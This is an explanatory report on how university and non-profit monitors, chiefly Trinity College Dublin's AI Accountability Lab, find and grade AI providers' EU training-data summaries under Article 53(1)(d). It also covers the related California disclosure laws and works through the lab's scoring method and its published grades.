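# Independent Monitoring of AI Providers' Transparency Duties and the University-Hosted Resources That Support It

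## What AI providers must publish and why outsiders check it

Independent monitoring of AI transparency duties means finding, checking and grading the documents that AI companies must publish by law. Universities and non-profit groups do this on their own initiative, independently of the companies and the regulator. The European Union has required companies to publish a summary of their models' training data since August 2025, and two California laws, one on training data and one on safety, took effect in January 2026. One of these groups, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, publishes a public register called *GPAI Training Transparency*. It links to every EU summary the lab's researchers have found, includes their grades for most of them, and lists the models for which they believe a summary is due but have found none.

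### Article 53(1)(d) and its purpose

The European duty comes from the AI Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. As a working test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation used to train a model with a billion parameters, so the class is large. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet this test and for models that don't, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is its provider, wherever the company is based and whether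 customers download the model or use it through an app or a programming interface.

Article 53(1) gives providers four duties. They must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, inform the businesses that build products on the model, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Point (d), in the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 53* page, also requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", on a form that the AI Office provides. Monitors concentrate on this last duty because anybody can read the summary, while the first two sets of documents go to officials and business customers and the copyright policy need only exist. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale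 harm, but they must still publish the summary.

Under Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the Act, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds other beneficiaries: people whose personal data was used in training, businesses that want to know how varied the data is before they build on a model, researchers, and customers who want to know whether a provider trained on what they typed. But Recital 107 also protects trade secrets and calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Much of the later argument about what makes a good summary stems from that phrase. For example, a novelist needs technical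 detail to find out whether a model was trained on her book, but the recital entitles her only to a broad summary.

### The template

Providers must use the Commission's template, which has three parts. The Commission published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect.

Part one, general information, identifies the provider and the model and gives the date the model reached the EU market. It also describes the data as a whole, including its types (text, images, audio or video), languages, cutoff date and amount. Providers report the amount only in broad ranges. For text, they tick one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion (a ten-thousandfold range), or more than 10 trillion.

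The second part lists data sources, and the required detail varies by type of source. A provider must name each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used in that medium. For material licensed commercially from rightsholders, it need only tick "yes" and state the medium because, the European Commission reasons, the rightsholders are already parties to those contracts. Other fields cover private datasets from other third parties, scraped web pages, data from the provider's own users, and synthetic data generated by another AI model. In the third part, on data processing, the provider describes how it respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining and what it did to remove illegal content.

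In the field on scraped websites, for example, a provider that ran its own crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) must name the crawler, give the months of collection, and describe the kinds of site it visited and how it behaved, such as whether it respected paywalls. The provider must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A provider that scraped two million domains would list 200,000. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

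The owner of a large news site can look for its domain in such a list, but a small blog probably won't appear because small sites seldom reach the top tenth. The Commission only recommends that providers answer when owners of small sites ask. Providers also don't have to list domains for pages that someone else scraped. If they trained on a ready-made copy of the web, such as the free archive Common Crawl, they report it as a public dataset instead. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that it is unclear whether the "size" that decides a domain's rank means file size, number of tokens or something else.

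### Dates, updates and modified models

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must publish the summary for a new model by the time they launch it on the EU market. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and they may omit information they can no longer reconstruct if they state and justify the gap. The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, as the European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

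In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the advocacy group Open Future called the 2027 date a loophole because it gave extra time to models already on the market when the law took effect. The loophole has shrunk since then because providers replace their models every few months, but a writer whose work was used to train a 2023 model may still have to wait for a summary. A few summaries have come out early, including those the AI Accountability Lab found for Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, two small language models from 2023.

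A provider that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a materially significant change. As WilmerHale also noted, the amount of extra training that triggers an update is undefined. Versions of a model may share one summary if its content would be identical for each. If their training data differ, a later version's summary need only cover the added data and link to the original's summary.

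The European Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes far less. A company that passes this threshold reports only the data it added and names the model it started from. The full account of one model may therefore be spread across two or three documents on different companies' websites, and if the first company has published nothing, the others cannot supply the missing information.

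### The 2026 amendment and the Code of Practice

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, and press coverage of the postponed deadlines can easily mislead on this point. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Article 53(1)(d) and its timetable alone. (The amending text does contain a change to an "Article 53", but that one belongs to the EU's aviation safety regulation.)

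The amendment changed the standing of the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers, while its chapter on safety and security addresses only the few with the most advanced models. A provider that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its duties. Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code through a formal implementing act. Now it only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the assessment. The European Parliament and Council justified the simpler procedure on the grounds that the code has limited legal effect, since it gives signatories no presumption of compliance.

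None of this affects the public summary. Its template is mandatory for both signatories and non-signatories, and the European Commission describes it as the sole guidance for the summary. The Code's copyright chapter covers the separate duty to have a copyright policy, so a monitor cannot infer from a provider's signature that a summary exists.

### California's two laws

AB 2013, a 2024 California law in effect since 1 January 2026, is closer to the European duty. It requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their own websites. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law covers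 systems released since January 2022. Because it has no official form, developers' summaries are harder to compare than European ones.

According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), this safety law applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times the Commission's working threshold for a general-purpose model. Each developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model of this size, giving the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and a way for users to make contact. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased model weights, and what rules they set for using the models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material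 risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Reports of critical safety incidents go to a state office instead, and from 2027 the public will get only anonymised annual summaries.

### Four questions about a disclosure

Checking any of these documents involves four questions:

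1. Does the document exist?
2. Is it complete?
3. Is it usable?
4. Is it true?

Completeness, correctness and usefulness are separate qualities, and a training-content summary that has one may lack the others. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), who devised the grading scheme behind the Dublin register, distinguish transparency from usefulness in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They define transparency as whether the provider gives the information clearly and fully, and usefulness as whether readers can find it, understand it and act on it. They count correctness as part of transparency, but there is a case for assessing it separately because it takes different evidence. Anyone can judge completeness by comparing the summary with the template, but judging correctness requires some knowledge of what the provider did.

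The AI Accountability Lab's post of 7 August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), gives examples of all four. OpenAI had published a summary for its model GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers could find none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other summaries were published but incomplete. Most providers named Common Crawl as a source without giving the version, though each version is a different collection of pages, and no provider listed the specific websites it had crawled. Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content is a usability problem, because a reader cannot tell from it whether Microsoft filtered anything.

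The example for truth is less clear-cut. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, accusing it of scraping users' comments to train its model Claude, and the researchers found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Reddit's allegation does not prove that the scraping happened, and leaving something out differs from stating something false, so the case does not answer the fourth question. The AI Office may not answer it either. It may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission has ruled out work-by-work checks of whether particular content went into a model.

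### Why outsiders took up the work

Public summaries are hard to find partly because providers don't have to send them to a central collection. A provider must publish its summary in a clearly visible place on its official website, and on every public channel through which it distributes the model. The AI Act creates an EU database for high-risk AI systems, but none for public summaries. Anyone comparing ten providers therefore has to search ten websites, and confirming that a provider has published nothing takes even longer. The researchers in Dublin call finding the documents the largest challenge of their project. They had expected simple searches to be enough, but according to the AI Accountability Lab, they found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident.

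The timing of enforcement mattered at least as much. The duty bound providers for a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The delay was meant to let the AI Office work with providers, especially signatories of the Code, so that new models could reach the market without hold-ups. But it also left nobody with the power to act on missing summaries, and many were missing. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) records no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series, all released after the duty began. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data. Blankvoort and colleagues searched up to 12 January 2026 and had five summaries to assess. In March,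 OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press.

Blankvoort and colleagues give two more reasons for stepping in. The Commission had issued a form but no criteria for judging the quality of a completed one. They also feared that the AI Office might not prioritize public summaries, because it also had to attend to prohibited practices and high-risk systems. That fear now looks at least partly overstated. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

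By then the number of known summaries had risen sharply, to 39 in the AI Accountability Lab's count of 7 August. In early December the lab's register listed 80 summaries, and another 46 models whose summaries its researchers believed were missing. Approaching enforcement probably explains much of the increase, though providers also released many new models in those months and the researchers kept searching.

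## Finding the documents and deciding which are missing

### The search procedure

A monitor can call a summary missing only if it knows which models should have one, and it has to compile that list itself. Blankvoort and colleagues started in January 2026 with six well-known providers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They found no summaries from these six, so they looked for smaller providers in the European Open Source AI Index, a database that compares how open AI models are. The four clearly labelled summaries they found came from Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing platform; the Swiss AI Initiative; the Polish project SpeakLeash; and Bria AI, which makes image models.

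The monitor next establishes when each model reached the EU market, since this determines whether its summary is due already or only in August 2027. The template has a field for the date, but if the summary is missing, the monitor has to rely on launch announcements, and providers sometimes launch in stages. For example, OpenAI first offered its three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to government-approved partners and planned wider access later, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article. If any of those partners was in Europe, the models may have reached the EU market before their public launch.

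The register's dates can also be wrong. Its page on GPT-5.5, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), lists the publication date as 7 August 2025, which is when OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives 23 April 2026. The error is harmless because both dates fall after the cut-off of 2 August 2025. But GPT-5 came out only five days after the cut-off, and a similar mix-up with a slightly older model would give the wrong deadline.

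Blankvoort and colleagues searched for phrases such as "public summary of training content" in search engines and tried the web-search functions of AI services, including ChatGPT. They also manually checked the repository page where a provider posts the model or its model card (a short description of the model), the provider's legal or compliance pages, and the technical report. They expected a summary to carry its official title or at least mention the AI Act.

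The lab saved a PDF of every summary before scoring it, in case the provider changed the text. On 9 July 2026, for example, it evaluated a version of the GPT-5.5 summary that OpenAI had last updated on 26 June. OpenAI later posted a version dated 29 July but still labelled it "v1", although the template asks for a version number and links to earlier versions. A reader who sees only the later version cannot tell that there was an earlier one.

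Saved copies of the surrounding web pages can also show when a summary appeared. In a copy from 3 June 2026, OpenAI's help page about the AI Act did not mention training summaries, but by 26 June OpenAI had added a line introducing them. GPT-5.5 had been on the EU market since April, and providers must publish the summary by the day of launch. Unless OpenAI had posted it somewhere else first, the summary was at least six weeks late.

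The last step is to record the models for which the search found no summary. The lab puts these in a separate list, which it calls preliminary, and asks readers to get in touch if they know of a summary it has missed.

### Where providers put their summaries

OpenAI still links to its summaries from that general help page, *EU AI Act*, and not from each model's documentation. A program that saves only the page's text keeps the sentence introducing the summaries but drops the list of links that follows it. Bria AI put its summary on Google Drive, behind a link in the "Security & Compliance" section of its website. Microsoft put its summary in a plain text file in the model's repository.

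Hugging Face built an interactive web page for its model SmolLM3. Blankvoort and colleagues had trouble exporting a copy, and Kieran Maynard had to extract the completed form from the application's source code. Maynard gathers summaries into a public dataset and describes the work in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Maynard found some of the summaries by working backwards from an academic survey and from model cards. Blankvoort and colleagues describe their effort as considerable but don't say how many hours it took.

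### What the counts include

The Dublin researchers' five documents from January 2026 included a doubtful one from Microsoft. On 24 March the ADAPT Centre, which houses the researchers' lab, reported in *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) that only four providers had summaries, all for small or open-source models. Between 7 August and 2 December, the lab's total rose from 39 to 80, and the number of models it believed to be missing a summary rose from 20 to 46.

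The figures of 80 and 46 don't show that providers have met the duty for 63% of models, because the 80 are documents and the 46 are models. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, for example, covers four models. The 80 also include summaries that providers published early for models with a 2027 deadline, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, but the AI Accountability Lab excludes models with that deadline from the 46.

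Most of the 46 entries on the missing list belong to companies that know about the duty and have shown that they can fill in the form. Nine providers that have published at least one other summary account for 36 of the entries. Google has 14 and Anthropic has six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. OpenAI has four: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, the open model GPT-OSS and the video generator Sora 2. The other ten entries belong to IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow, which have no summaries in the register.

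A model's absence from the list of missing summaries doesn't mean that its provider has complied. In August the AI Accountability Lab could find only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named several other Chinese providers that had recently released models. By December it had found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. GPT-5 appears on neither the list of summaries found nor the list of those missing. The same is true of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 the lab had singled out as comparable with the larger American models.

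### Hard calls

It was unclear whether Microsoft had published a summary for Phi-4. In the model's repository, Blankvoort and colleagues found a file titled "Data Summary" that was laid out much like the template but lacked some sections. Nothing in it indicated that it was the summary required by the AI Act. They counted it anyway, reasoning that people looking for the summary there would take this file for it. Microsoft therefore got credit for publishing something, but also the worst grades of the five. The ADAPT Centre's count of four providers apparently leaves Microsoft out, whereas Maynard's count includes it. Monitors could avoid this choice by adding a separate category for documents that resemble the template but don't mention the law. This would also be fairer to Microsoft, which may not have meant the file as its legal summary.

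It is harder to decide whether summaries are missing for GPT-5.6. The AI Accountability Lab's register page *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives the model's release date as 9 July 2026 and links to a summary last updated on 23 July. The researchers could not find a summary for Sol or Terra. In August they considered that OpenAI might not need a separate one for Sol if Luna was Sol's base model and the two did not differ significantly.

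But the European Commission is stricter. A summary that covers two models must name both, and if their training data differ, the later model needs its own summary. Either way, there should be a document that names Sol.

OpenAI may read the rules differently. Its summary for GPT-5.5 states that the information on types and quantities of training data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats the sentence. If OpenAI regards Sol as a later release of a model it has already documented, it may believe that it has done enough. But the sentence doesn't specify which models it includes, and it doesn't cover other required information, such as the date when data collection ended. If it were sufficient for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI would not have needed a summary for Luna either.

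OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes the training data of Sol and Luna together in one paragraph. This is weak evidence that the two share their data, because the paragraph begins with almost the same words OpenAI used for GPT-5 a year earlier.

The lab treats models like Luna and Sol as separate, partly because it believes both pose systemic risks. The naming rule is a better reason, since the duty to publish a summary doesn't depend on systemic risk. Under that rule, the "missing" label for Sol looks right. If the two models' training data really are the same, OpenAI could resolve the "missing" label by adding Sol's name and market date to Luna's summary.

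Google is difficult to check because a single document covers several models. The lab objected to broad labels such as "Gemini Pro family" for models that Google had trained in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often show important differences. A monitor can check whether a family document names every version it covers and gives the date each reached the EU market, as the template specifies. A model that isn't named belongs on the missing list, even if Google meant to include it. Missing names might explain some of Google's 14 entries, such as the smaller Gemini models, but probably not the video generator Veo 3.1.

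For a fine-tuned model, the monitor needs to know who did the fine-tuning and whether it passed the one-third compute threshold, which outsiders can rarely tell. SpeakLeash fine-tuned a Mistral model to build Bielik and published a summary, so nobody had to decide whether it was required to. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model that SmolLM3 was made from. Blankvoort and colleagues assumed that the earlier model predated the duty and deducted no points, though they were unsure how the law treats such cases. They suggest that the template should ask at the start whether a model is new or modified, and require either a link to the original model's summary or a reason why there is none.

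### What an absence means

In December 2025 Open Future argued that large providers were ignoring the duty, and suggested two motives. The companies might be delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first. They might also be reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same material, which is all the publicly available data they can get.

Maynard reached a milder conclusion in a post written before enforcement began in August 2026. Maynard found summaries for 11 models from seven providers, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, and attributed this mostly to timing, since older models have until 2027. In this view, a published summary mainly showed that a provider had launched a model recently or wanted to look open, and most of the absent companies were using the later deadline.

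The release dates favour Open Future. The OpenAI, Google and Mistral models it named were released between 7 August and early December 2025, so none of them qualifies for the later deadline of 2027. The timing explanation also fits Maynard's own examples badly, since they include Mistral and Anthropic's Fable 5, which Maynard calls Anthropic's current flagship. It does work for older models, but the lab's list of missing documents is meant to exclude those. If the lab has its dates right, the 2027 deadline explains none of the 46 entries.

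Dates can't establish motive, however. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required, while Mistral didn't reply. Google and OpenAI may have been telling the truth, or they may have been stalling. The Dublin researchers, writing in Tech Policy Press in March, presumed that the companies were exploiting a "legal gray area". That phrase is too generous, because the duty was already in force and only the penalties were not. OpenAI last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could impose fines. The timing is consistent with providers deliberately delaying but doesn't prove it.

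Some documents listed as missing have simply not been found. By 7 August the lab had come across summaries from Anthropic and Mistral, although Maynard had listed both companies as absent. The companies may have published the summaries after Maynard compiled the list, or Maynard may have missed pages that the lab found only by accident.

A company may also be missing from a collection only because the collector hasn't added it yet, so its absence isn't necessarily evidence of noncompliance. Maynard's *EU AI Act*, on the dataset's website, describes the dataset as a starting set covering Google, Meta and Microsoft, fewer providers than in the post.

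The dataset is more useful for comparing the summaries it does contain. It has one row for each field that a provider filled in, and it converts the template's three size ranges into ranks from 1 to 3. The ranges are so broad that SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, falls into the same top range for text as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5. Every provider in Maynard's post reports using public datasets. OpenAI and Meta also report using user data, while the open European projects do not.

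### How wrong labels arise

On 26 August 2026 Euractiv reported, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form. A monitor that wrongly labels a document "missing" may now draw a regulator's attention to a company that has done what the law requires.

A summary can be wrongly labelled "missing" because the monitor overlooked it or the provider published it after the last search. The label can also be wrong because no summary is due yet, either because the model reached the EU market before August 2025 or because it is not on that market.

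Small models pose a further problem, since some of them may fall short of the 10^23 operations in the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 2 billion parameters then reaches the threshold only after about 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^9) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^23

The missing list includes two models from the Italian company Almawave with "2B" in their names, which suggests they have about 2 billion parameters. Whether they pass the test depends on how much data Almawave used to train them. An outsider would normally look for that in the public summary, but the relevant range there is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so even if Almawave ticked it, the outsider still couldn't tell whether the models pass.

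The lab's missing list gives only the name of each model and its provider. Readers can't check an entry without repeating the research. It would be easier to check, and to correct, if each entry also gave:

- the date when the model reached the EU market, and the source for that date
- the places searched and the date of the last search
- any summaries of related models that the researchers read to see whether they named this one
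- whether the provider had replied to a question about it

The provider's reply is particularly valuable because a search can never prove that a document doesn't exist. When Euractiv asked in January, Google and OpenAI answered that they were still studying the requirements and did not point to a summary, which is better evidence of absence than any number of searches. Where a provider doesn't answer, "not found as of 2 December" is a safer label than "missing" because it is limited to what the researchers know, and readers can see when it has gone out of date.

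### A central portal

Blankvoort and colleagues propose that the AI Office host all public summaries on one website, with an online form to guide providers through the questions. The Commission has already said it aims to offer the template as an online form. Maynard also wants an official registry and expects that, without one, finding the next hundred summaries will be a "scavenger hunt".

A portal would end most of the searching. It could also record when each summary arrived and keep earlier versions, so monitors would no longer depend on their own saved copies. If the form made providers select each model they meant to cover, it would be clearer which models a family document applies to.

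If using the proposed portal were voluntary, a model's absence from it would prove little, because the summary might still be on the company's own website. Making it compulsory would probably require a change to the law. Even then, the portal would show only what providers had submitted. To identify missing summaries, the AI Office would also need a list of the general-purpose models on the EU market, with their dates, and would have to decide cases like Sol and the small Almawave models itself. That would take considerable work, but its decisions would carry an authority that a university's list doesn't have.

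Providers could make their summaries much easier to find without waiting for a portal. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, ask providers to use the official title, link to the summary from the model's repository, keep all their legal documents in one place, and add the page information that search engines rely on. They also ask providers to keep old versions and show where to find them. None of these steps would require providers to disclose more about their data.

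## Grading a training-data summary

The Dublin researchers score each summary they find on up to 242 questions and turn the results into two letter grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues devised the scheme with two imaginary providers in mind. They wanted it to help a provider that fills in the form conscientiously to improve, and to expose one that leaves gaps or answers evasively.

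### The questions and their weights

To decide what to measure, the researchers surveyed studies on judging the quality of technical documents and data. They found 54 papers, kept seven, and listed 16 qualities that at least three of the seven used. They then cut the list to six, which they call dimensions. Four of these make up transparency:

- **Clarity:** readers can understand the information and are unlikely to misread it.
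- **Completeness:** the provider has given the information the template asks for.
- **Consistency:** terms and formats match, both within the summary and across the provider's other documents.
- **Correctness:** the information is accurate.

The other two make up usefulness:

- **Accessibility:** readers can easily obtain the document and find their way around it.
- **Comprehension:** the people it is meant for can understand it.

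The scheme divides the template into seven sections and adds an eighth for the document itself, with questions about where the provider published it, its version number and its date. Each question, or metric, belongs to one section and one dimension. If a field requires several pieces of information, the researchers split it into separate metrics. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details has four. The researchers check whether the name is there, whether the contact details are there, whether the name identifies a specific organisation, and whether the contact point is more than a general business address.

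An evaluator scores each metric as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and multiplies the score by a weight between 1 and 25. The researchers set the weights by discussing how important each piece of information is and what readers lose without it. The format of a date has a weight of 1. The list of scraped domains has four metrics with a weight of 25 each: whether the list exists, is accurate, is easy to access and is readable.

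Because the weights vary so much, the number of metrics in a section says little about its influence on the grade. Adding up the published weights gives these totals:

| Section | Metrics | Maximum points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 30 | 54 | 3% |
| General information | 54 | 220 | 12% |
| Public datasets | 26 | 323 | 17% |
| Private datasets | 27 | 258 | 14% |
| Scraped data | 46 | 566 | 30% |
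| User data | 14 | 88 | 5% |
| Synthetic and other data | 28 | 212 | 11% |
| Data processing | 17 | 172 | 9% |
| Total | 242 | 1,893 | |

A reader who mainly wants to know whether a provider trained on its users' conversations should look at that section's score, because it barely affects the overall grade.

Correctness accounts for about a fifth of the transparency points. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, evaluators assume an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, and can lower the score later if it turns out to be false. A plausible false answer therefore earns the same points as a true one until someone finds the error.

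### From scores to a grade

The final calculation is a weighted percentage, done once for the transparency metrics and once for the usefulness metrics:

Score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score on a metric (0, 0.5 or 1), w is its weight, and n is the number of metrics that apply to the summary. The AI Accountability Lab converts the result into a letter:

| Grade | Minimum score | Label |
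|---|---|---|
| A+ | 95 | Excellent |
| A | 90 | Highly satisfactory |
| B+ | 80 | Satisfactory |
| B | 75 | Acceptable |
| C+ | 60 | Adequate |
| C | 50 | Marginal |
| D+ | 40 | Inadequate |
| D | 25 | Unsatisfactory |
| F | 0 | Unacceptable |

The pass mark is in effect 60, because the lab describes documentation with a C as "not transparent and useful".

The usefulness grade for Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's family of language models, is a good worked example because its training-data summary lost only four points. The AI Accountability Lab publishes percentages, but the points can be worked out from the weights. One comprehension metric, with a weight of 2, covers whether the document clearly indicates what has changed since the previous version. The lab's *Apertus* (2026) lists the lack of a clear indication as a fault, so the summary earned neither point. It lost another point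 because it doesn't tell readers where the Swiss team will announce updates. That left 6 of the 9 comprehension points in the document section. With all 10 accessibility points, the section's usefulness score was 16 out of 19, or 84.21%.

In the general information section, the summary lost one point of 16 because the Swiss team didn't state whether it would go on training the model on new data. It earned all 39 points for public datasets and all 66 for data processing. No usefulness metrics applied in the other four sections. The total is therefore:

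100 × (16 + 15 + 39 + 66) / (19 + 16 + 39 + 66) = 100 × 136 / 140 = 97.14

That is an A+.

### A mismatch in the published method

In their paper, Blankvoort and colleagues describe a different calculation. They write that they average the metrics within each dimension, then the dimensions within each section, and finally the sections. All sections would then count equally, so the 14 metrics on user data would matter as much as the 54 on general information. But the totals they print don't come from that procedure. The table compares them with plain averages of the section scores in the paper's appendix:

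| Summary | Transparency, as published | Transparency, plain average | Usefulness, as published | Usefulness, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 82.50 (B+) | 86.3 (B+) | 86.01 (B+) | 69.8 (C+) |
| Apertus | 92.90 (A) | 95.2 (A+) | 97.14 (A+) | 94.5 (A) |
| Bielik | 88.02 (B+) | 93.2 (A) | 71.11 (C+) | 83.5 (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.30 (D) | 34.5 (D) | 24.54 (F) | 36.3 (D) |
| Bria 3.2 | 86.97 (B+) | 92.5 (A) | 94.74 (A) | 90.3 (A) |

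Seven of the ten grades would change if the scores were calculated as the paper describes. All ten published totals match the weighted percentage on the lab's methodology page, so the scores are reproducible and the mistake is in the paper's description.

The choice matters most for Bielik and SmolLM3, which would swap usefulness grades under a plain average of the sections. Bielik's summary earned only 53 of the 103 usefulness points for scraped data. That section accounts for more than a third of the 270 points that applied to the summary, but it would count for only a sixth of a plain average. SmolLM3's summary scored zero for usefulness on synthetic data, which would lower a plain average considerably, but in the actual calculation it lost 12 points out of 168.

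The method the researchers used is better than the plain average they described. A provider that didn't scrape any websites can answer "no" to the opening question on scraping, leave the rest of the section blank, and get 100% for the section with six points. In a plain average, that 100% would count as much as full marks from a provider that had described its crawlers and listed thousands of domains.

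The paper also contains smaller errors, none of which changes a grade. It gives clarity totals of 82.25% for Apertus and 28.89% for Phi-4, while the lab's website gives 85.8% and 30.23%. Only the website's figures fit the overall scores. The main results table also gives Phi-4 and Bria usefulness scores for scraped data, where the appendix has "N/A".

The scores have also changed since. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, as of 2 December 2026, gives Apertus 90 for transparency and Phi-4 32. Bria 3.2 has moved up from an A to an A+ for usefulness. The lab had said that it would probably revise its metrics as it graded more summaries, which may explain the changes, but the overview gives no reason for them. Anyone who cites a grade should therefore include its date.

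### Apertus and Phi-4 compared

Apertus had the highest scores of the first five summaries and Microsoft's Phi-4 the lowest. Both scored 87.04% for the transparency of the document itself, and Apertus scored only slightly higher on general information, with 74.62% to 70.59%. The difference came from the six sections on data sources and data processing, where Apertus lost no points, while Phi-4 earned 59 of the 335 applicable transparency points and none of the 78 usefulness points.

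Microsoft's (2025) data summary for Phi-4 describes the kinds of material used but gives almost no information about where it came from. It lists filtered public documents, synthetic "textbook-like" data, and acquired academic books and question-and-answer sets, and puts multilingual data at about 8% of the total. Microsoft answered "Yes" when asked whether it used public datasets, but named none, and gave the same one-word answer on synthetic data. When asked whether it had used personal data, it replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) records the section on scraped data as missing.

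Phi-4 earned 5 of 135 transparency points in the public datasets section, three of them for consistency. A provider that names no datasets also can't link to them, specify their versions or explain how it selected from them, so one omission lowers its score on several metrics.

Apertus lost 36.5 of its 514 transparency points, 33 of them in the general information section. The AI Accountability Lab found the description of the content, "public text-only data derived mainly from web documents", too generic and suggested naming categories such as educational web pages, code and mathematics. The Swiss team had trained on text in about a thousand languages but didn't specify which EU languages were among them. It had also put information about consent and toxic content in the wrong field. The researchers were right that readers may overlook misplaced information, but the penalty can be steep,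 because the metric for keeping such information out of the content field has a weight of 10, the same as the metric for describing any content at all.

The March version has the same scores as the original, but its notes are more helpful because they suggest specific changes. In January 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had given the Swiss team only stock comments, such as that the information should be "simple and clear".

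Phi-4's F needs two qualifications. Microsoft released the model in December 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027. The grade was also close to a D: the summary earned 26.5 of the 108 usefulness points, and a D required 27. It had lost half a point because it was not easy enough to find.

### Fields that don't apply

Leaving out inapplicable metrics is fair to providers, but it means that the percentages are based on different point totals. Metrics worth 1,276 points applied to Bielik, whose makers scraped websites and used public and synthetic data. Metrics worth 536 points applied to Bria 3.2, an image model that Bria AI trained only on licensed data. The template requires little information about such data, so Bria's A for usefulness means that the company met a small set of requirements well. A photographer can't find out from the summary whether Bria AI licensed her pictures,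 and the template doesn't require the company to tell her.

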